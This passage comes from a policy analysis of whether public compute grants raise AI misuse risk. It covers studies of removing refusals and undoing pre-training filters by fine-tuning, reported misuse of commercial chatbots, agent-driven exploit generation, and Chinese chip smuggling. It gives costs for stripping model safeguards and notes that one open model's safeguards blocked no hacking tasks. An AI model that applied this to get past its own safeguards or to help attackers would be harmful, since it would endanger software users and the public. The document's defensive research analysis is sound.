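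### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals exposes nothing about a subject the model never learned, so an attacker has to teach it that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard that is. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each, using about 15,600 GPU-hours per model. Before training some of them, the team removed documents related to biological threats from the data. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents.

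The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on the removed subject and about the same on everything else. On a cleaned-up set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the two main filtered versions scored 34% and 35%. When the answer options weren't shown together, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered versions scored 24% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

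The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. By the rule of thumb, this takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 13 GPU-hours. The paper reports 17 hours on two H200 chips, which have more memory than H100s but do about as much computation. This comes to 34 GPU-hours if it describes a single run, or 9 if it covers all four runs that the team made against each model. The later study *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) takes it to cover all four and estimates a cost of about $50 per run.

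O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted this training throughout, while Maiwald and colleagues say the same 305 million tokens were enough to recover the lost performance. The disagreement makes little difference for compute policy, because even if full recovery required ten times as many tokens, it would take about 130 GPU-hours.

The filtered models still withstood hostile training more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pre-training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filter added less than 1% to the training compute. But O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands.

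They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than compute. The public dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though the dataset covers only harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. Training on it takes 13 GPU-hours, which would cost about $36 at October's average price. A dataset of dangerous information could be much harder to put together, because few people have the expertise. It is unknown how much data an attacker needs or how good it has to be.

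An attacker can also give the model the missing information as text instead of training the model on it. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered model did. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore offers less protection when the knowledge is easy to find, although the model then also adds less to what a search engine provides.

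The team ran its tampering experiments on Isambard, a British university supercomputer. Experiments using a few dozen GPU-hours show how an attack works, but they also show developers which defences fail, so an official who looked only at the compute used couldn't have distinguished this project from a malicious one.

### Newer defences

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by repeatedly pushing the model away from an unwanted subject during pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model with 1 billion parameters, undoing the effect took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model.

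On one H100, the difference is between about 2 seconds and 46 seconds of compute. Nobody knows whether the advantage would keep growing in models that take thousands of times more compute to train. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which introduced a more precise filtering method, also used medicine as a stand-in because the researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. More public compute for this kind of research could reduce the risk from every open-weight model whose developers adopted the results.

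*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were slow to relearn. The researchers rewrote a model's parameters in an equivalent form. This changed neither its training data nor its answers, but it reversed which of two models relearned faster. The slow relearning may therefore have come partly from how the parameters happened to be arranged. The objection applies to particular training runs and doesn't show that filtering is useless, but it makes it riskier to assume that other models will show the same resistance.

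Tests on biological models are closer to the case that earlier looked most worrying for public compute, a specialized model with no general-purpose equivalent. Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected the rest. Most of the decline came from one family of viruses, so the filter gave much less protection against others.

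Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost $47 to $79, and recovering the ability to predict mutation effects took less compute. The compute needed rose with model size, from under half a GPU-hour at 150 million parameters to between three and four at 650 million. The recovered model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would not matter to someone interested only in viruses.

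Sometimes an attacker may not need to fine-tune a model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2 still held useful information about viruses in its internal calculations, even though its developers had excluded many viral genomes from its training data. The researchers read these calculations directly and predicted the effects of mutations about as well as with a model whose training data had not been filtered this way.

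### Estimates for larger models

None of the filtering experiments used a model anywhere near the size of today's best open-weight ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them on each token. Training it on 300 million tokens would take

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 58 GPU-hours. At a tenth of the efficiency of the Apertus run, it would be 580 GPU-hours, which cost about $1,600 in October.

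Memory is a tighter limit than computation. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model requires at least 25 chips. Training that changes every parameter typically takes about eight times as much memory, or 200 chips, not counting the space for intermediate results. Methods that change only a small part of the model need far fewer chips, and compressing the parameters reduces the number further.

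Two hundred chips would finish 580 GPU-hours of work in about three hours. But a small team would have trouble finding 200 chips with fast connections between them for an afternoon. If a cloud company rented them only by the week, the team would have to pay about $92,000 for 33,600 GPU-hours and would use less than 2% of them. A public supercomputer already has the chips and the network, so even a small grant could solve this problem. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, this advantage would be larger than one would expect from the total number of hours.

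Recovery might also take many more than 300 million tokens. One way to guess how it scales is to express each recovery as a share of pre-training compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, the hostile training used about 0.04%. The largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to pre-train, so its recovery used 0.25 to 0.4%. For a general model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, like several recent open-weight ones, shares of 0.04 to 0.4% would be roughly 2,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours.

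The protein study's shares of training compute would come to 5,400 to 9,300 GPU-hours for a biological model the size of Evo 2. If the compute needed instead rises in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be only 190 to 320 GPU-hours. Someone with $50,000 could pay for either amount. Training such a model from scratch without the filter would take 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than the largest British award.

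These estimates extrapolate over a factor of up to a thousand in pre-training compute, and the evidence on the trend conflicts. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with model size, but they gave every model the same amount of pre-training data. They note that an earlier study of language models found the opposite. The estimates also assume that the developer filtered the data effectively. For gpt-oss, OpenAI halved the amount of some biology data and removed material on weapons. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model for which OpenAI had not halved that data, so an attacker would have had little to restore.

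### Benchmarks, experts and data

Benchmark scores are an indirect measure of danger. On the public test of biological knowledge used in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, about a third of the test. Even a perfect score on the remaining questions would show only that a model knows facts. It would not show that a person could use the model to make a weapon, because producing a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

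Tests of refusals have a different weakness, because a model can agree to a harmful request and then give useless instructions. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much capability a model could lose, some attacks produced models that seemed more harmful but had become much less capable, so the danger score alone overstated the risk. Hacking competitions likewise leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult, such as defenders who notice and respond.

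The experimenters were also unusually capable. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training software, specialist datasets the company had already built, and other OpenAI models to produce more data. They point out that a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of this material. A less skilled attacker with the same number of GPU-hours would probably achieve less, and trials with human participants are better suited to measuring the difference.

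However, researchers try a limited number of attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. The time needed to remove refusals fell from hundreds of GPU-hours to minutes in two years. Results on how little compute an attack needs are therefore more durable than claims that a defence held.

### Hazardous alterations that need a grant

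The table groups the experiments and estimates by the tiers used for public allocations, at October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. Someone with $50,000 could buy about 18,000 GPU-hours at that price, so a small grant of 100,000 hours matters most for jobs that need between 18,000 and 118,000.

| Alteration | Approximate GPU-hours | Approximate cost | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing suppression in a 1-billion-parameter model (Glarou and Jaggi) | 0.01 | 4 cents | small |
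| Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model (*Badllama 3*) | under 1 | under $2.50 | small |
| Undoing a filter in a 3-billion-parameter protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 12–20 | $33–55 | small |
| Training a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | 9–34 | $25–93 | small |
| Training a trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens | 58–580 | $160–1,600 | small |
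| Undoing an effective filter in a large open-weight model | 2,000–21,000 | $5,500–58,000 | small |
| Reinforcement learning with a million attempts | 7,700–77,000 | $21,000–211,000 | small |
| The budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed | 360,000–3.6 million | $1–10 million | large to flagship |

Apart from OpenAI's, the alterations that researchers have measured cost less than $100 in computing time. Anyone with the skill to make them can afford the compute, so a grant adds nothing except possibly access to enough connected chips. For a large filtered model, only the top of the estimated range exceeds what $50,000 would buy, and only slightly.

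Large-scale reinforcement learning is the best candidate for a hazardous alteration that needs a grant. Its cost depends on how many times the model attempts a task and how long each attempt is. Suppose a model that uses 32 billion parameters on each token makes a million attempts, averaging 30,000 tokens. Producing each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so the total is

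8 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (10^6 × 3 × 10^4) ≈ 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

This would take 7,700 GPU-hours at the efficiency of the Apertus run. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips much less efficiently, because the model generates text one token at a time and some chips sit idle until the longest attempts finish. At a tenth of the efficiency, the run would take 77,000 GPU-hours. That is four times what the team with $50,000 could buy, but well within the total it would have with a small grant. Ten million attempts would require a large grant.

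Whether a run like this would produce a dangerous skill is much less certain. Frontier developers have made rapid progress with reinforcement learning, which suggests that it can improve a model a lot when there are enough good tasks. OpenAI's experiment, the closest public test of the hostile case, found little benefit in cybersecurity despite excellent software and an assumed budget far larger than a small grant. The team blamed the model's general weaknesses and the limited range of its data, neither of which extra GPU-hours would have fixed directly. A stronger base model and several thousand realistic tasks might give a different result.

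Reinforcement learning on granted compute is a more plausible route to hacking skill than to biological weapons. A computer can check automatically whether code breaks into a test system, so an attacker could score millions of attempts cheaply. The only definitive check on a new biological protocol is to carry it out in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. The model can practise on written biology questions instead, but then it learns to answer as the test-setter would.

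A malicious team would also have to win the award by describing a different project to reviewers, then use the machine for weeks under its members' names. It would need suitable hazardous tasks and the skill to run reinforcement learning on a shared machine, which the engineers at the Swiss centre found difficult. Yet it would have to be too poor to spend about $200,000 on chips. A few such teams may exist, but p₁ exceeds p₀ only for them.

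Honest projects may be a more likely source of the same capability. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for legitimate cybersecurity or general science could also make it more dangerous. For example, a university group might use a grant of 80,000 GPU-hours to train a model that finds and fixes software flaws, then publish it for other defenders. Attackers could download it too. If it worked better than any existing open model, the grant would have added a capability that few people could otherwise afford to build, without anyone misusing the machine.

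## Evidence on what limits criminals, terrorists and lone misusers

Few of the people known to have used AI for crime or terrorism seem to have been short of compute. Most used commercial chatbots and coding tools, which run on the provider's chips and cost little to try. Lack of skill, materials and access to targets seems to have limited them more. Compute may be becoming more important in cybersecurity, where models now do part of the skilled work and an attacker with more chips can run more models.

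### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers measure how much a model helps with a harmful task by comparing people who have it with people who don't. They call the difference in success uplift. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

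All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received training only in basic safety and had to work out for themselves which reagents to request. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual parts of the sequence than with completing all of it. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

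The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a 26% lower chance of success to more than double the chance. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

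The trial had only nine completions in total, so its main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on novices, but poor evidence against a moderate one. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

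The heaviest user in the trial went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. On an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, this would take

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^6) ≈ 9 × 10^16 FLOP,

or about a tenth of a GPU-hour at the efficiency of the Apertus run. Even at a tenth of that efficiency it would cost less than $3. If all 77 people had used as much as the heaviest user, the total would have been about 70 GPU-hours. Hidden reasoning and repeated reading of long conversations could raise the figure several times over without making it expensive. Within the model group, people who used more tokens were not clearly more successful at cell culture, though the estimate is imprecise. A grant of 100,000 GPU-hours would have done almost nothing for these people.

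The effect is much larger on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them. On a virology troubleshooting test where experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28% and recent models alone scored 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

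Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing and watching, is the usual explanation for the gap between performance on screen and in the lab, but it can't be the whole explanation. Consistent with it, both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. In the molecular cloning task, models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so the result could soon be out of date.

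Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists. In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees without laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria, but the pilot was far too small to settle the question.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial that found a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This judgement may well be wrong. The institute's panel had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core sequence.

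### Where known misusers got their models

A trial measures how much a model helps volunteers with tasks the researchers chose. Reports of real misuse show what people with harmful aims did, including how they obtained a model, but lack a control group.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese group had used its model Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, according to a summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The group sent its requests through Anthropic's own API. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described how an operator used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign against 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services (CoinGeek gives a short account). In both cases the computation ran on chips that Anthropic was paying for.

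The most detailed evidence on terrorists comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, one former member describes foreign trainers gathering the leaders in a room and demonstrating the tools with a projector. Juelich thinks step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions gave the militants something beyond the expertise they already had.

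Other extremists economize on a much smaller scale. Staff at Moonshot, an organization that counters online threats, told the German broadcaster DW that they had seen extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This Moonshot has no connection with the Chinese AI company. People who split a subscription are short of money, but they are buying a chat service.

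So far, the evidence linking criminals to open-weight models is mainly talk. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

| Case | Source of the model | Basis of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organizations, 2025 | commercial coding tool | the provider's investigation |
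| Espionage campaign, 2025 | commercial API | the provider's investigation |
| Boko Haram factions | mainstream chatbots and assistants | interviews with former members |
| Extremists on Telegram | shared commercial subscriptions | monitoring of channels |
| Russian-language hacking forums, 2026 | open weights, hosting unknown | forum posts, no confirmed attack |

None of the five cases is confirmed to involve stolen accounts, but providers would have trouble recognizing one that did, because a stolen login looks like an ordinary customer's. Whether an account was stolen matters little for compute policy, since a thief who takes over an account also gets to use the provider's chips.

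We can't use the table to estimate what share of misuse runs on open models, because AI companies investigate their own customers, and someone who runs a downloaded model on rented chips leaves no record with the model's developer. Juelich's interviews do not have this bias, because she could ask people what they had used whether or not a company had noticed. But former members of an armed group may exaggerate or know only what their own unit did.

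In a broader study, researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde searched a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. They concluded that AI had not yet brought cybercriminals the breakthrough many feared (Onat 2026, *Edinburgh-Cambridge-Strathclyde Study*). CoinGeek adds that forum members used coding assistants much as ordinary developers do, to complete code or look things up, and that the assistants mostly helped people who could already program. The most capable criminals may not discuss their methods on forums, and the study came out too early to cover the strongest models of 2026.

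The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase between June and September 2026, according to polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Polls of individuals three months apart would miss a modest rise, or one that mainly affected companies.

### What a wealthy cult could not do

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several specialists in biological risk cited the attack in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) because they worry that AI could make a similar one easier.

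The Aum Shinrikyo cult is a useful test case because it had money, its own laboratories, and members with university training in chemistry and biology. It tried for several years to make biological weapons, but its releases of anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines. Its sarin was impure and crudely delivered.

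More computing power would have fixed none of these problems directly, though good advice might have fixed some. A capable model without safeguards could perhaps have pointed out that a vaccine strain was useless, but that exchange would take only a few thousand tokens. The case therefore supports worrying about access to models much more than about access to GPU-hours. It also covers only one group, which came unusually close to success, and groups that gave up earlier left less of a record.

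Such groups are rare partly because few people have both the wish and the ability to kill large numbers of people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, as saying that there is so little terrorism because "most people don't want to do terrorism". Academic grants go to people who have the ability, but very few of them want to use it.

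### What 100,000 GPU-hours would run

So far the amounts of inference have been trivial. An operation with hundreds of AI agents, models that take actions on a computer over many steps, needs more because agents use compute for as long as they work. Fine-tuning a model, by contrast, is a one-off cost, which was under $100 for most hazardous alterations in the experiments described earlier.

A model the size of Kimi K2 needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP to process one token, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A GPU-hour would therefore process about 16 million tokens at the efficiency of the Apertus run. Models use chips more efficiently when reading a long input than when writing text. Agents do a lot of both, so they probably process between about 1.6 million and 16 million tokens per GPU-hour.

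We can convert tokens into attempted attacks using tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt of that size costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

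| What a 100,000 GPU-hour grant would provide | Low efficiency | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 160 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Attempts of 100 million tokens | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Price of the same number with GLM-5.2 | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| Price of the same number with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1,900 | $19,000 |

Renting the chips would cost $274,000 at October's price. The team with $50,000 could instead buy about 1,100 attempts with GLM-5.2, or 42,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, more than the grant would support even at high efficiency. DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker in this test, and AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. Still, a would-be attacker who wants tokens has little reason to apply for a grant of GPU-hours.

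Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens in just over three hours on his hardest task. At that pace, a grant of 100,000 GPU-hours would keep between 14 and 140 agents running continuously for a month. The same amount of compute will support more agents over time, whether it is granted or bought. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

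A commercial service does not give attackers privacy, because the provider can monitor their requests and close their accounts. Attackers can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own or rented chips, which are not hard to find at this scale. The open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it fits on a single machine with eight H100s if each parameter is compressed to one byte. Renting such a machine costs about $16,000 a month. An attacker who wants secrecy has little reason to use a national supercomputer that has its users' names and institutions on file.

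### How cyber success rises with tokens

Models succeed at more cybersecurity tasks when given more tokens, within limits. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human expert work, that it completes half the time. The Decoder reports that in a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The larger figure comes from rerunning the tasks that the model had failed, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt.

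At the price AISI gives for Claude Opus, 10 million tokens cost about $8.50. The gain from using five times as many tokens was therefore measured at a level of spending almost anyone can afford, and increasing a budget from $50,000 to over $300,000 may not have a similar effect.

AISI tested models with higher token budgets and found where extra tokens stop helping. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the models could well do worse on a real one.

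Results are better where an attacker can try repeatedly in private. Heelan gave agents based on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to take control of software. The agents produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios, mostly in under an hour each. A run limited to 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. On harder variants, spending more kept producing solutions until his budget ran out. QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of a major browser's JavaScript engine, so he does not claim the same results for Chrome or Firefox.

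On a real browser, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and got two working exploits, both of which needed some of the browser's defences switched off. If "several hundred" means 400, each run cost $10 and succeeded one time in 200. An attacker would then need n runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, where

1 − (1 − 1/200)^n = 0.9,

which gives n ≈ 460, or $4,600. In this kind of search, an attacker with a larger budget can partly make up for a weaker model.

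A better model has had a larger effect. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. This test is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because a published fix shows the attacker where the flaw is. But Epoch AI's exploits worked after a single click by the victim, while Anthropic's were crude and worked only in a weakened test environment. At that price, the team with $50,000 could make 50 exploits, and a small grant would be worth about 270 more.

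### The cyber lag of open models

Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by roughly half a year. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that test specific skills, and one from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3, and Lyptus Research put an earlier model in the same series 5.7 months behind. The three groups used different tasks, so their agreement is more convincing than any single estimate.

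Even when the lag is measured in months, the difference in capability can be large. In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps that AISI had seen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but remained "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" (CAISI). According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which succeeded GLM-5.2 as the top open model, again found a wide gap on browser exploits, and Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking tasks.

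A grant doesn't shorten this wait for anyone who can't train a better hacking model than the open-weight companies do. It only affects how many copies they can run.

### If models remove the skill barrier

All the misusers described so far worked when skill was scarce. Heelan argues that this is changing, and expects that a group's ability to break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a related worry about biology, warning in an essay quoted by Transformer that renting powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If Heelan and Amodei are right, the experience of past misusers, who were not short of compute, is weak evidence about future ones.

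In exploit development, their case is already fairly strong. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits by itself for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and complete attacks for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. The company concludes that the shortage of people who can take software apart has "largely fallen away" as a bottleneck. Anthropic sells these models and has reasons to present them as powerful, but Epoch AI's results with an open model also support this conclusion.

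The argument is weaker for the rest of an intrusion. According to Heelan, tokens can replace skill when an agent can search for solutions without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check them. It also helps a great deal if the agent can search offline. An agent trying to move through a live network unnoticed has to search on the network itself, where one wrong action can end the operation.

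Biology fails more of them because checking a protocol takes a laboratory. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents can run biological design software for people who could not run it themselves, and let experts test many more designs than before. Both uses require compute. According to the same analysis, laboratories may eventually become automated enough for models to run experiments and learn from the results, and a shortage of compute would then matter far more for biological weapons than it does now.

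The formula for marginal risk treats a capability as something an actor either has or lacks, so it needs a small change where tokens become the limit. More compute lets an attacker who can already produce exploits attack more targets, so the grant raises H and barely changes p. For the team with $50,000, a small grant multiplies the number of exploits by about six. The harm probably grows by less, because many exploits would affect the same software, and somebody still has to choose victims, collect ransoms and avoid arrest.

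Free GPU-hours would therefore matter most to the applicant described earlier, who has the skill and intent, lacks the money and can win a research award. A profitable ransomware gang already has the money, and most terrorists could not direct hundreds of agents. A graduate student with a grudge or a debt might fit the description, and offline exploit searches on a university allocation could look exactly like legitimate security research. Defenders can use the same searches to find and fix flaws in their own software, and far more defenders than attackers are likely to apply.

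Heelan suggests that automating the work of engineers who keep large computer networks running would be an early sign that the other stages of hacking are also coming to depend on how many tokens an attacker can use. This work resembles an intruder's because a single mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be irreversible. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated it. If firms start selling agents that do it reliably with general-purpose models, attackers could probably use the same models inside a victim's network, and their access to compute would then matter at every stage of an attack.

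## Evidence on which rival states lack compute

States are more likely than criminals or terrorists to have most of what they need except compute. A large state can hire engineers, collect data and pay for laboratories, and it may want AI for weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. In the earlier example, a small grant added almost nothing to what a state with $100 million could buy, but that assumed the state could spend its money freely. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can't, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and the United States restricts who may have them. Access limits these four states more than price does, so free time on another country's machine could be worth more to them than its market value.

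### China's shortage

China has by far the most compute of the four. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would then be about 2 million. (An H100 equivalent is the number of chips of another type that match one H100 in operations per second.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 1.74 million at the same date, so by these estimates China had only slightly more than one American company. Both figures are uncertain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because the country discloses so little.

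Chinese developers say that chips limit them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek blamed the model's narrower general knowledge on a smaller training run. These statements deserve some caution because a company may be lobbying its own government or playing down chips it should not have. DeepSeek also started with an unusual stockpile. Its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first US chip controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

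The United States forbids sales of A100, H100 and newer Blackwell chips to China, but now considers sales of the H20 and H200 case by case (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, presumed that it would refuse such licences until its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to American users, and the buyer must screen people who log in remotely (Federal Register, 2026). In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

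Beijing causes part of the shortage itself by discouraging purchases of American chips to help Huawei and other domestic suppliers, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. The shortage has slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them, since companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba still publish many of the best open-weight models.

### How the smuggling estimate works

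Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the export side, it listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each sells, using investigative reporting and an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

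Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI's median guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. Two cases also make up about 90% of the alleged smuggling. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the remaining 50,000 may or may not be in China.

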